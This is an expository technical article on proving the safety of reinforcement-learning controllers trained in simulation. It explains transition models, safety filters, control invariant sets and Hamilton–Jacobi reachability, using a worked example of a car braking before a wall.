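# Safety guarantees for policies trained in simulation: known dynamics, reachability and invariant sets in reinforcement learning

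## Policies trained in simulation and what a safety guarantee states

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for walking robots, drones and vehicles, and they do much of the training in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would move. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each situation. Training alone does not ensure that the policy will never crash the machine. A safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that it never will, under stated assumptions. Such a proof requires information about how the machine's state changes over time. A simulator seems to contain this information, but whether a proof can use it depends on its form.

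### The learning problem

The standard mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process, which Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states; for a car approaching a wall, a state could consist of the distance to the wall and the speed. A is the set of actions, such as braking harder or softer. T is the transition model, also known as the dynamics: for a state s and an action a it gives the probability of each next state s′ (a probability density, if states vary continuously). The reward r is a number that the learner receives for each transition, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum

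E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include any effect of the past that still matters, such as the temperature of the brakes. The description also assumes that the policy has access to the whole state. A simulator can provide this, but a real robot has only its sensor readings.

Control engineers usually write the transition model as a function, s′ = f(s, a, d). The disturbance d represents whatever the state s and action a don't determine, such as wind, motor wear and model errors. If d has a known probability distribution, this is another way of writing T, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. If the engineer knows only that d lies in some set D, the model gives a set of possible next states without their probabilities.

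In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl. The simulated physics advances 200 times a second, and the policy chooses target positions for the joints 50 times a second. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, lasts 10 seconds, so the policy makes 500 decisions per episode.

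A learner of this kind learns that falling is bad by falling many times, which is one reason to train in simulation. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025), a report on NVIDIA's robot simulator, adds that physical data are slow and expensive to collect and include few of the events that matter most for safety, such as high-speed collisions and hardware failures, because people avoid causing them deliberately. The other reason is speed. NVIDIA's earlier simulator cut training times from days to hours by running the whole training loop on a graphics processor. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), which tests a newer engine, reports 2.03 million simulated steps per second on one processor when running 8,192 copies of a simple cart-and-pole task in parallel, but only 8,860 steps per second for pushing a soft body.

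A simulator approximates the real dynamics, and a policy can score well in it by exploiting the errors in the approximation, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. A high score in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the policy is safe on the real machine, and it does not prove that the policy is safe even in the simulator.

### Equations, derivatives and samples

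People who say that they "have" the dynamics of a system can mean quite different things by it.

If the dynamics are available as written equations, with a formula for f and a description of the disturbance set D, one can reason about whole sets of states at once. For example, one can ask whether any state in a given region, under any disturbance in D, still leads into the wall when the brakes are fully applied. Krasowski and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to compute a set containing every state the system could reach after an action and check that the whole set is safe. This set may be too large, in which case the check rejects some harmless actions, but it must never omit a reachable state. A much simpler model than the simulator's own equations will do if it is conformant, meaning that its predicted sets contain the behaviour of the real system.

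A differentiable simulator returns the next state and its derivatives, which give the rate at which that state would change with a small change in the action, the current state or a physical parameter such as friction. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists several such simulators that run on graphics processors, among them Brax and NVIDIA's Warp and Newton. An engineer can use derivatives to decide which way to adjust a policy and to fit a simulator's parameters to measurements faster. They help less with a proof, because a derivative describes the dynamics at a single point. A proof about a region also needs a bound on how quickly the dynamics can vary anywhere in it, and the simulator's output at sampled points does not supply one. Contact makes derivatives less useful still. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) reports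 that the sudden jump at a contact produces wrong derivatives, and that the derivative of the contact force is zero while two objects are not touching, so it gives no sign that a car is about to hit a wall.

The weakest form of access to the dynamics is a black-box simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns one sampled next state. This is enough for training, because the common policy-gradient methods differentiate only the policy and use sampled episodes to estimate which changes would raise the reward. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) notes that this approach needs no derivatives of the physics and handles contact well, but that the noise in its estimates grows with episode length and the number of action dimensions.

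Samples can also be used to bound the probability of failure. If a policy completes N independent episodes without failing, its failure probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. At the cart-and-pole speed above, an hour of simulation gives some 7.3 million episodes of 1,000 steps each, so if none failed, the bound would be roughly 4 in 10 million. This is a strong result for episodes drawn at random in the same way as the test episodes. It cannot rule out a particular starting state from which the policy always crashes, because a test visits only finitely many of the infinitely many states in a continuous state space.

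These categories overlap somewhat. The source code of a physics engine is technically a complete written transition model of the simulated machine. But few proof methods can handle its contact solvers, friction rules and numerical integration, so most users treat the engine as a black box.

### Failure sets and safety filters

Proving that a policy is safe requires first defining failure. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) do this with a failure set F, the states that the system must never enter, such as those in which a car has hit a wall. All other states form the constraint set, but some of these are unsafe because failure is already unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

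This delay between the bad action and its result is the central difficulty. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, illustrate it with a car on a bend. If the steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second, the car may still be on the road but in a state from which no steering can keep it there. A rule that intervenes only when the next state would be a failure therefore acts too late.

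A safety filter sits between the policy and the machine, checks each proposed action, and changes it if it could lead to a failure. In the ideal version that Hsu and colleagues define, the filter leaves an action alone whenever the next state is certain to remain in the maximal safe set, the largest set of states from which some choice of actions can avoid failure forever. The policy can then be any neural network, because the proof concerns the filter. The filter still needs a model to predict the consequences of an action before the machine carries it out. The three families of filter that Wabersich and colleagues survey use quite different mathematics, but all of them rely on a model of how the system evolves.

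### How strong the claim is

Papers on "safe reinforcement learning" make claims of very different strength. The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. It needs no model and can work. On the squatting task, Mestres and colleagues found that an ordinary algorithm with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as their own constrained method. But the right penalty weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. In a drone experiment, heavier penalties made training unstable.

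The constrained Markov decision process replaces the penalty weight with a limit. It adds to the tuple a cost c, which is zero or positive at each step, and a budget B, and it requires that

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ B.

Because E is an average over episodes, a policy can meet this requirement and still be unsafe in some of them. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25, in which a policy has cost 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and cost 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within the limit. If a cost of 100 stands for a crash, the policy crashes in one episode out of ten. It could crash in one out of four and still comply, since its average cost would then be exactly 25.

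Tetteh and Fleming also measured trained policies. They ran five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. In the costliest tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so the figures reflect generally poor constraint satisfaction as much as high-cost episodes hidden by the average. The clearest example of hidden high-cost episodes is constrained policy optimization, which on one task had an average cost of 19, within the budget, but averaged 139 in its costliest tenth of episodes.

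Some papers guarantee with high probability that expected cost stays within a limit, which readers can easily mistake for a stronger guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy the algorithm selects meets the limit on expected cost. This guarantee covers a policy's average cost, so single episodes can still exceed the budget.

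A probabilistic guarantee, in the sense that matters for crashes, bounds the chance that an episode contains any failure at all:

P(sₜ ∉ F for all t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for all t" matter because some papers bound the probability separately at each step. Suppose each of the humanoid's 500 decisions is safe with probability 0.999. If failures at different steps were independent, the probability of completing the episode without a failure would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61.

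A limit on expected cost can imply a guarantee for the whole episode if the cost is chosen carefully. If each step in the failure set has a cost of 1 and the expected total is limited to δ, then the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most δ, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Mestres and colleagues prove a version of this result and stress that the converse fails. For example, a policy that fails in 1% of episodes and spends 100 steps in the failure set each time satisfies the probability constraint for δ = 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, which is 100 times the limit.

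The experiments used a smoothed form of this cost because the direct probability constraint tended to stall learning. The policies transferred to a real humanoid and drone. The paper acknowledges that the experiments did not meet some assumptions of its theorems, including the required number of simulated runs per update. The good behaviour on hardware is therefore an empirical finding that the theorems do not certify.

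A hard guarantee has no δ. It requires

sₜ ∉ F for all t ≥ 0 and for every sequence of disturbances in D.

How strong the guarantee should be depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues would accept a probabilistic guarantee for a robot vacuum cleaner that occasionally bumps into things. They are wary of one for autonomous driving, because the events that cause the worst accidents are rare and can disappear in a probabilistic assessment. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods, which give hard guarantees, do not apply without a conformant model, whereas penalties and cost limits need no explicit model because the learner picks up the safety requirement from experience.

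### The form of every guarantee

A hard guarantee states that, for every starting state in a given set and every disturbance in D, the system described by f never enters F under this policy. A probabilistic guarantee replaces D with a distribution and permits a given probability of failure. Hsu and colleagues explain that a guarantee sets out conditions under which a specified kind of failure will not happen. They report a common objection that people who seek such guarantees are chasing "absolute safety", and reply that it misunderstands what a guarantee is. Brunke and colleagues similarly argue that the guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

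The assumptions therefore matter as much as the proof. The set of starting states may be too small to be useful. The policy may also be safe but useless, since a robot that starts at rest in an empty spot and stays there is provably free of collisions with fixed obstacles. In the guarantee, "never" may refer only to the instants at which the policy acts, which are 0.02 seconds apart for the humanoid, and a careful proof has to cover the time in between. The policy may be the bare network or the network together with a filter, and a proof for one does not apply to the other. Finally, f describes a model, which may treat a leg as rigid when the real leg bends under load.

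An engineer can try to compensate for errors in the model f by treating them all as disturbances in the set D. Hsu and colleagues observe that some choice of f and D always fits the system's past behaviour. In the extreme case, the disturbance is the next state and D contains every state. Although no real behaviour could contradict that model, no policy could be proved safe under it, because the next state might always be a failure. A smaller D makes a proof possible, but someone must then show that the real machine's disturbances stay within D.

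## Why a known transition model makes a guarantee possible

### What samples cannot rule out

A car is driving towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by up to 5 m/s². An engineer has a long log of the car's behaviour, in which each entry records a state, an action and the next state. Suppose no entry covers full braking at exactly 14.4 m from the wall and 12 m/s. Two different cars could have produced this log. In the first, the brakes always work. The second is identical except that full braking in that state has no effect for a tenth of a second. A car needs 12²/(2 × 5) = 14.4 m to stop from 12 m/s, so the first car stops just at the wall, while the second hits it at about 3.5 m/s.

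Any method that uses only the log must give both cars the same verdict. If it certifies the first car as safe, it also certifies the second, which is unsafe. A method that never certifies an unsafe car therefore cannot certify the first one. More data would not change this, because a finite log always leaves some untried state where a second car could differ.

A log alone can sometimes be enough to certify a policy, but only under further assumptions. If the policy only ever repeats states and actions already in the log, an engineer can certify it by assuming that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the same state and action always lead to the same next state. If a deterministic system has only a few states and actions, the engineer can try every combination, and the log is then a complete table of the transition model.

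Most people would rightly dismiss the second car as absurd, because brakes don't fail at one exact combination of speed and distance. But they know this from how brakes work, which isn't recorded in the log.

On a real machine, some of the transitions the learner has not yet observed are crashes. Research on learning without causing such failures is called *safe exploration*. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the basic obstacle as having to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. A learner with no other information can only guess, so the paper sorts earlier work by what it assumes the learner has, such as full knowledge of the safety constraint or a fallback action known to be safe.

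### What failure-free tests do show

Tests are much more useful to an engineer who will accept a probability instead of a guarantee. If each episode fails independently with probability p, all N episodes succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For large N, this drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, so 10,000 episodes without a failure bound the failure probability at about 0.03% per episode, with 95% confidence. The calculation uses no information about the dynamics, so it works for any policy and simulator, however complicated.

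A crash rate of 0.03% may be too high. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each stopping 20 times a day, makes 20,000 stops a day, and six of those would end in a crash at that rate. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion episodes.

The bound also holds only for the conditions and the policy tested. If every episode took place on a dry road at no more than 15 m/s, the result gives no bound for a wet road or for 20 m/s. Further training produces a new policy that needs new tests. The 95% confidence level means that a policy with a failure rate above 0.03% would pass the test less than one time in twenty. An engineer who tests a hundred policies and keeps one that passes can no longer rely on this figure, because each bad policy tested is another chance for one to pass by luck.

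### Knowledge that is enough for a proof

A hard guarantee therefore needs information beyond past samples. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, write that without prior knowledge of the dynamics "formal guarantees for a policy are generally impossible", though "generally" allows for exceptions like the parked car. Their method requires a deterministic model, given either as equations in which the action enters linearly or as a differentiable simulator.

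Unlike a log of samples, a simulator counts as knowledge because the engineer can query it about the exact state and action the machine is about to use, before the machine acts. Querying a simulator of the second car at 14.4 m would reveal the brake failure. This helps only if the simulator is right about the real car, and Yun and colleagues assume that it is.

A proof can do without exact knowledge of the dynamics if it has an assumption that rules out systems like the second car, such as linearity. If the state consists of n numbers and the next state is a fixed linear function of it, then observations from n linearly independent states determine the function everywhere. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses this fact in an algorithm that starts with a set of linear systems known to include the true one and tries only states that are safe for every system still consistent with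 the data. The algorithm either identifies the true system in at most n such trials or proves that learning it safely is impossible.

A guarantee can also come from a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much a safety margin can change per unit of distance between states. If the margin changes by at most 2 per unit and is at least 3 at a tested state, then it is non-negative at every state within 1.5 units of that state. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) repeats this step to extend a known safe region outward. Its guarantee is probabilistic because it estimates the margins from noisy data.

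*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred papers that prove properties of systems from data. It divides the guarantees into those that are statistical, those that use Lipschitz bounds, and those that use known structure, such as monotonicity. For the braking car, monotonicity means that if the car can stop in time from 12 m away at 10 m/s, it can also do so from any greater distance and at any lower speed. One test then covers a whole region of distances and speeds, provided that the engineer has grounds to believe the car is monotone in this way.

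The assumed model can also be approximate, with a bound on its error. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes such a model and at least one policy already certified under that model. If the model comes from a simulator, the error bound has to cover the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between how the simulator and the real machine respond.

### Control invariant sets and the proof by induction

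Even with a perfect transition model, an engineer cannot check every future trajectory one by one, because there are infinitely many and they never end. The engineer can instead find a set of states that the system never has to leave.

Let C be a set of states that contains no failure state. C is a control invariant set if

for every s in C there is an action a such that f(s, a) is in C.

If disturbances are present, the set has to be robust. C is a robust control invariant set if

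for every s in C there is an action a such that f(s, a, d) is in C for every d in D.

A single action has to work for every disturbance, because the controller chooses it before it observes which one occurs. A drone in a narrow corridor might have one action that is safe against a gust from the left and another that is safe against a gust from the right, but no action that is safe against both.

For each state s in C, call an action safe if every possible next state is in C:

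A_C(s) = {a : f(s, a, d) is in C for every d in D}.

The filter lets the machine carry out only actions in A_C(s). The proof that the system never fails is by induction. The system starts in C. If it is in C at step t, then A_C(sₜ) contains at least one action, because C is robust control invariant. Whichever of these actions the machine carries out, and whichever disturbance in D occurs, the next state sₜ₊₁ is also in C. The system is therefore in C at every step, and C contains no failure state.

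Krasowski and colleagues state a version of this result for episodes of finite length, in which the last state needs no safe action because the episode ends there. Computer scientists use the same reasoning to verify programs. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) notes the analogy with an inductive invariant, a property that is true when a program starts and that every step preserves. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), Leslie Lamport introduced this notion of safety in 1977 for proofs of program correctness.

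The proof uses the transition model only to show that every possible next state is in C, so it doesn't depend on how probable each next state is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ordinary Markov decision process with transition probabilities, but defines invariance using only the support of the distribution, which is roughly the set of next states that can occur. Under this definition, a gust with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one that blows half the time, so an engineer has to know how strong the gusts can be but not how often they come.

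A hard guarantee may be impossible when the model has no bound on its disturbances. Simulators often add normally distributed noise, which can take any value. If such noise affects every part of the state, every state is a possible next state, and no set that excludes failure can be invariant. To get a hard guarantee, the engineer must cut the noise off at some limit, and the guarantee then holds only while the real disturbances stay within that limit.

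The proof does not depend on the learned policy either, since only actions in A_C(s) reach the machine. Oh and colleagues prove that a filtered system stays in the safe set for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces, including the untrained network at the start, which acts more or less at random. Yun and colleagues trained a policy together with a filter to fly a simulated drone through a vertical loop under a 3 m ceiling that the planned path crosses. When they removed the filter after training, none of the test episodes was safe. When they attached the filter to a policy that had trained without it, every episode was safe, although the drone followed the planned path 41–45% less accurately than one trained with the filter.

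### The largest such set

Control invariant sets vary in size. The single state of a car standing still in front of the wall is one, but a filter that used it would never let the car move. Larger sets leave the policy more freedom, and there is always a largest one. The union of two control invariant sets is also control invariant, because each state in the union belongs to at least one of the two sets and has an action that keeps the system in that set. The same holds for the union of all control invariant sets that exclude failure, which is the maximal safe set.

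Oh and colleagues prove that from any state outside the maximal safe set, no fixed policy can avoid failure with certainty. Suppose some policy could. The states from which this policy is certain never to fail would form a control invariant set, because the policy must lead from each of them to another such state. Adding them to the maximal safe set would give a larger safe set, which is a contradiction. With disturbances, the system may still avoid failure from a state outside the set if the disturbances happen to be mild, but no fixed policy can guarantee it.

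The induction works for any control invariant set, so a filter does not need the maximal one to be safe. This helps in practice because finding the maximal set takes a lot of computation for all but small systems. A filter that uses a smaller set rejects some harmless actions.

### Continuous time and Nagumo's condition

The equations of a physical machine usually give a rate of change, ẋ = f(x), where x is the state, so induction over steps does not apply directly. But because the machine moves continuously, a trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, and it is enough to check the dynamics there.

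The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the condition in 1942. In the modern form that Ames and colleagues give, the set C contains the states where a smooth function h is non-negative, so that h = 0 on its boundary. Provided that the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary, C is invariant exactly when

ḣ(x) ≥ 0 at every x where h(x) = 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. By the chain rule, it equals ∇h(x) · f(x), the dot product of the gradient of h and the velocity of the state, so calculating it requires knowing f. The condition means that the velocity at the boundary must point inward or along the boundary.

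*Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024), an English version of the 1942 paper, shows that Nagumo assumed only that f is continuous. Under that assumption, his boundary condition ensures that at least one solution stays in the set, but others may leave. For example, if ẋ = 2√|x| and the set is x ≤ 0, the velocity is zero at the boundary point x = 0, so the condition holds. The solution that stays at 0 remains in the set, but x = t² also starts at 0 and satisfies the equation, and it leaves the set immediately. Nagumo excluded such cases with a further theorem, which limits how fast f can vary near the set. Control engineers usually assume a Lipschitz bound on f for the same reason.

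Other mathematicians rediscovered the condition more than once. Ames and colleagues mention Bony and Brezis around 1970, and researchers in the 2000s who wanted to verify hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

Nagumo's equation does not include actions. Viability theory extends the analysis to systems that a controller can steer. Jean-Pierre Aubin and others developed it from the 1970s to study how systems in biology, economics and engineering can stay within given limits. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of starting states from which at least one possible evolution stays within the limits forever. If a controller chooses the evolution and there are no disturbances, the viability kernel of the constraint set is the maximal safe set. The boundary condition then requires that, at each boundary point, some allowed action makes ḣ non-negative.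 Control barrier functions extend this condition to the interior of the set.

### A car that must stop before a wall

The braking car illustrates these ideas with two state variables, the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The action is the acceleration a, which can be as low as −5 m/s². The car has hit the wall if d < 0. Its brakes can stop it but cannot drive it backwards. There are no disturbances for now.

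Under full braking the car takes v/5 seconds to stop and travels at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/10 metres. If d is at least this large, the car can stop in time. If d is smaller, full braking is too weak, and any gentler braking takes the car further. The maximal safe set is therefore

d ≥ v²/10.

A car 9 m from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s has not hit anything yet, but it needs 10 m to stop. Whatever it does, it will hit the wall at 3.2 m/s or more.

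Nagumo's condition confirms that the set is control invariant. Let h = d − v²/10, the distance to spare. Since d falls at the rate v and v changes at the rate a,

ḣ = −v − (v/5)a = −v(1 + a/5).

With a = −5 this is zero, so a car on the boundary that brakes fully moves along the boundary until it stops at the wall. Braking less hard makes h fall. The 5 comes from the transition model, so if the real brakes are weaker, the set is not invariant.

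A policy that acts every 0.1 seconds cannot start braking at the very moment when the car reaches the boundary. Its filter has to look at the end of the step. If the acceleration is constant during the step, then

d′ = d − 0.1v − 0.005a and v′ = v + 0.1a.

Putting a = −5 into these equations gives d′ − v′²/10 = d − v²/10, so full braking leaves the distance to spare unchanged over a step, just as in continuous time. If the car stops partway through the step, it has travelled at most the distance it had and stays where it is. Full braking is therefore always safe, and the induction proof applies.

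Suppose the car starts at d = 11.5 m and v = 10 m/s, and the policy proposes an acceleration of +2 m/s² twice. The first action would leave 10.49 m at a speed of 10.2 m/s, from which the car needs 10.40 m to stop, so the filter allows it with 9 cm to spare. The second would leave 9.46 m at 10.4 m/s, from which the car needs 10.82 m, so the filter has to replace it with braking of at least 4.57 m/s². The car goes from accelerating to braking almost as hard as possible in a tenth of a second, which is safe but uncomfortable.

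The check at the end of each step covers the whole step. The formula for ḣ shows that no allowed action can make h rise while the car is moving forward, so if h is non-negative at the end of a step, it was non-negative throughout.

### Why checking the next state is not enough

A simpler filter would refuse an action only if the next state is a collision. Suppose that the policy keeps proposing +2 m/s² from the same start:

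| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.50 | 10.0 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 10.49 | 10.2 | 10.40 |
| 0.2 | 9.46 | 10.4 | 10.82 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 11.0 | 12.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 12.0 | 14.40 |

The simple filter allows the first ten actions because none of them ends in the wall. It blocks the next one, at 1.0 seconds, because that action would take the car past the wall. The car is then half a metre away and moving at 12 m/s, so even with full braking it hits the wall at 11.8 m/s, or about 42 km/h. Braking could have prevented the crash until shortly after 0.1 seconds, but the filter did not intervene for most of a second after that. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

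A filter that looks only a fixed time ahead can approve a state from which a collision is unavoidable. Suppose it checks whether some choice of actions avoids a collision for the next second. At 20 m/s and 39 m from the wall, the car passes because it can brake for a second and still have 21.5 m left, but it needed 40 m to stop. The time that the filter must look ahead grows with the speed, and it may be hard to determine for a more complicated machine.

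The inequality d ≥ v²/10 avoids the problem because it already accounts for the entire future, so the filter only has to predict one step and check whether the result satisfies the inequality. Krasowski and colleagues describe an alternative for when no one has computed such a set in advance. The filter predicts several steps ahead and accepts the action only if the predicted path avoids failure and ends in a smaller set already known to be safe. For the car, this smaller set can be the states in which it is standing still in front of the wall, so the prediction has to continue until the car has stopped.

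## Computing the largest safe set with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

For the braking car, the formula for stopping distance gives the maximal safe set directly. Most machines have no such formula, but Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the set numerically from the transition model. It assigns each state a number, the smallest safety margin the system will have from then on if the controller acts as well as possible.

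### The safety value function

Let h(s) be the current safety margin, a function that is negative exactly in the failure set. For the car, h(s) = d, the present distance to the wall. Without disturbances, the safety value function is

V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s.

V(s) depends only on the worst moment of a trajectory, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable from s. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set.

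V satisfies an equation that involves only one step of the dynamics. The worst margin on a trajectory is either the margin now or the worst margin from the next step onwards, whichever is smaller. The action has no effect on the margin now. If the controller takes action a, the next state is f(s, a), and the best it can achieve from there is, by definition, V(f(s, a)). It should therefore choose the action that makes this as large as possible:

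V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

For the car, the solution is V = d − v²/10, the distance left when the car comes to rest after full braking. Full braking keeps this quantity constant and gentler braking reduces it, so the maximum over a is d − v²/10. That is never more than d, so the right-hand side equals V, as required. At 9 m and 10 m/s, V is −1 because the car needs 10 m to stop, one metre more than it has.

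A safety filter can allow an action a in state s if V(f(s, a)) ≥ 0 and otherwise replace it with the action that gives the highest V(f(s, a)), so V defines both the safe set and the emergency manoeuvre.

The equation has other solutions besides V. If h is never below −100, the constant function −100 also satisfies it, and that function labels every state unsafe. V is the largest solution. If W is any solution and we always choose the action that leads to the highest value of W, the equation implies that W(s₀) ≤ W(s₁) ≤ W(s₂) ≤ … along the resulting trajectory. It also implies that W ≤ h everywhere. W(s₀) is therefore no larger than any margin on this trajectory, and so no larger than V(s₀). An algorithm meant to find V has to approach it from above.

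### The disturbance as an opponent

With disturbances, the margin has to hold up against the worst of them:

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of min over d in D of V(f(s, a, d))}.

Suppose a disturbance can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case the car slows at 4 m/s², and V becomes d − v²/8. The car now needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so at 11.5 m from the wall its value is −1 instead of 1.5. It will probably still stop in time, but this is no longer guaranteed.

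The American mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of such problems in the 1950s as games between a pursuer and an evader. Even when the disturbance is wind or worn brakes, treating it as an opponent covers every disturbance in D at once. In some problems the opponent is real. In Air3D, a standard test case with two aircraft, the disturbance is the steering of the aircraft that is trying to cause a collision.

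The order of "max" and "min" determines whether the action or the disturbance is chosen first. Here "max" comes first, so the controller must choose its action without information about the current disturbance, as in a robust control invariant set. It observes the resulting state before it acts again, so it can respond to past disturbances.

In continuous time, the controller and the disturbance do not take turns. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use the standard solution of giving the disturbance a nonanticipative strategy. This is a rule that maps the controller's whole action signal to a disturbance signal, such that if two action signals agree up to some time, the disturbances also agree up to that time. The disturbance can therefore react instantly to the present action but cannot exploit future ones. This gives it a slight advantage,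 which makes the analysis conservative. The advantage disappears if the action and the disturbance enter the dynamics as separate additive terms.

### The equation in continuous time

Let V(τ, x) be the value when the game lasts for a further time τ. In *ConDR* (2026), Givens, Johnson and colleagues write the equation for it as

max{∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − h(x)} = 0, with V(0, x) = h(x),

where

H(x, p) = max over a of min over d in D of p · f(x, a, d).

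The Hamiltonian H is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V against the worst disturbance. Because the larger of the two terms must be zero, V never exceeds the present margin h, ∂V/∂τ never exceeds H, and at least one of them equals its bound. If the worst moment is now, V = h. If it is still to come, extending the game changes V at the rate H. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, or more exactly a variational inequality. Without a disturbance, it is called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation.

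If V settles down as τ grows, the time derivative vanishes and the condition becomes

min{h(x) − V(x), H(x, ∇V)} = 0.

For the car without disturbances, H is the maximum over a of −v(1 + a/5), the expression from Nagumo's condition. This maximum is zero. Since h − V = v²/10 is never negative, the smaller of the two terms is zero, so the equation holds at every state, not only on the boundary of the safe set.

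V often has creases, where it has no gradient. For example, a drone flying straight at a post can dodge left or right, and V has a crease along the line where both are equally good. Mathematicians therefore use the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that allows creases. Under standard conditions on f and h, it is unique over a finite time horizon and equals the value of the game.

### The grid algorithm and its cost

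The usual way to compute V is to store it at the points of a grid:

1. Place a grid over the relevant states. For the car, this could be 100 distances and 100 speeds.
2. Set V₀ = h at every point.
3. At each point, compute the next state for every combination of action and disturbance. It will usually fall between grid points, so estimate its value by interpolating between the neighbours.
4. For each action keep the lowest value over the disturbances, then take the highest over the actions. The new value at the point is this number or h, whichever is smaller.
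5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values stop changing.

Solvers for the continuous-time equation do much the same, but they estimate ∇V from the differences between neighbouring points.

After k rounds, the grid holds the best margin the controller can guarantee for the next k steps. This margin can only fall as k grows, so stopping too early leaves the safe set too large. For example, the car at 39 m and 20 m/s passed the one-second check although it could no longer stop. Its value is still 21.5 after ten rounds of 0.1 seconds and turns negative only in round 34.

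Wabersich and colleagues apply the method to an inverted pendulum that must stay within 0.3 radians of upright, with a motor limited to 3 newton-metres of torque. They first built a safe set by hand from a linear controller, but it covered only a small part of the allowed states. They then computed the maximal set on a 101 × 201 grid.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per dimension, the two-dimensional car needs 10⁴ points, a system with six state variables needs 10¹², and one with ten needs 10²⁰. At four bytes per value, these grids take up 40 kilobytes, 4 terabytes and 400 million terabytes. Each round also has to update every point for every action and disturbance. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), engineers have used grids in practice on systems with at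 most six dimensions. A rigid drone has twelve, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate.

The structure of a problem sometimes allows it to be solved in fewer dimensions. Two aircraft have six state variables between them, but only their relative position and heading matter for a collision. Givens and colleagues could therefore solve the six-dimensional problem exactly, up to grid error, on a three-dimensional grid with 81 points per side.

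### Discretisation error and the claim of a proof

Solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation on a grid gives only an approximation to V. Books and papers often describe Hamilton–Jacobi reachability as a formal verification method, which is accurate for the equation but not for these computed values. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point out in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that the usual solvers become exact only as the grid spacing goes to zero. On any actual grid, they may label unsafe states safe.

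In the example of the drone and the post, suppose two neighbouring grid points lie 20 cm to either side of the collision course. V is 0.1 at both points, because the drone can just swerve clear, but −0.1 halfway between them, where it can't avoid the post on either side. Interpolation gives 0.1 at the midpoint, so the filter treats an unsafe state as safe. For the braking car, interpolation happens to err in the safe direction, because V curves downwards as speed increases and a straight line between two points on the curve lies below it.

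A finer grid reduces the error, but it is hard to know in advance how fine the grid must be. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) states that every method of this kind assumes a sufficiently fine grid. One practical test is to compute the same set in two ways and compare the boundaries. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) did this with between 50 and 300 points per dimension, and the gap between the two boundaries fell below one grid spacing. This agreement is reassuring, but two calculations on similar grids can share an error.

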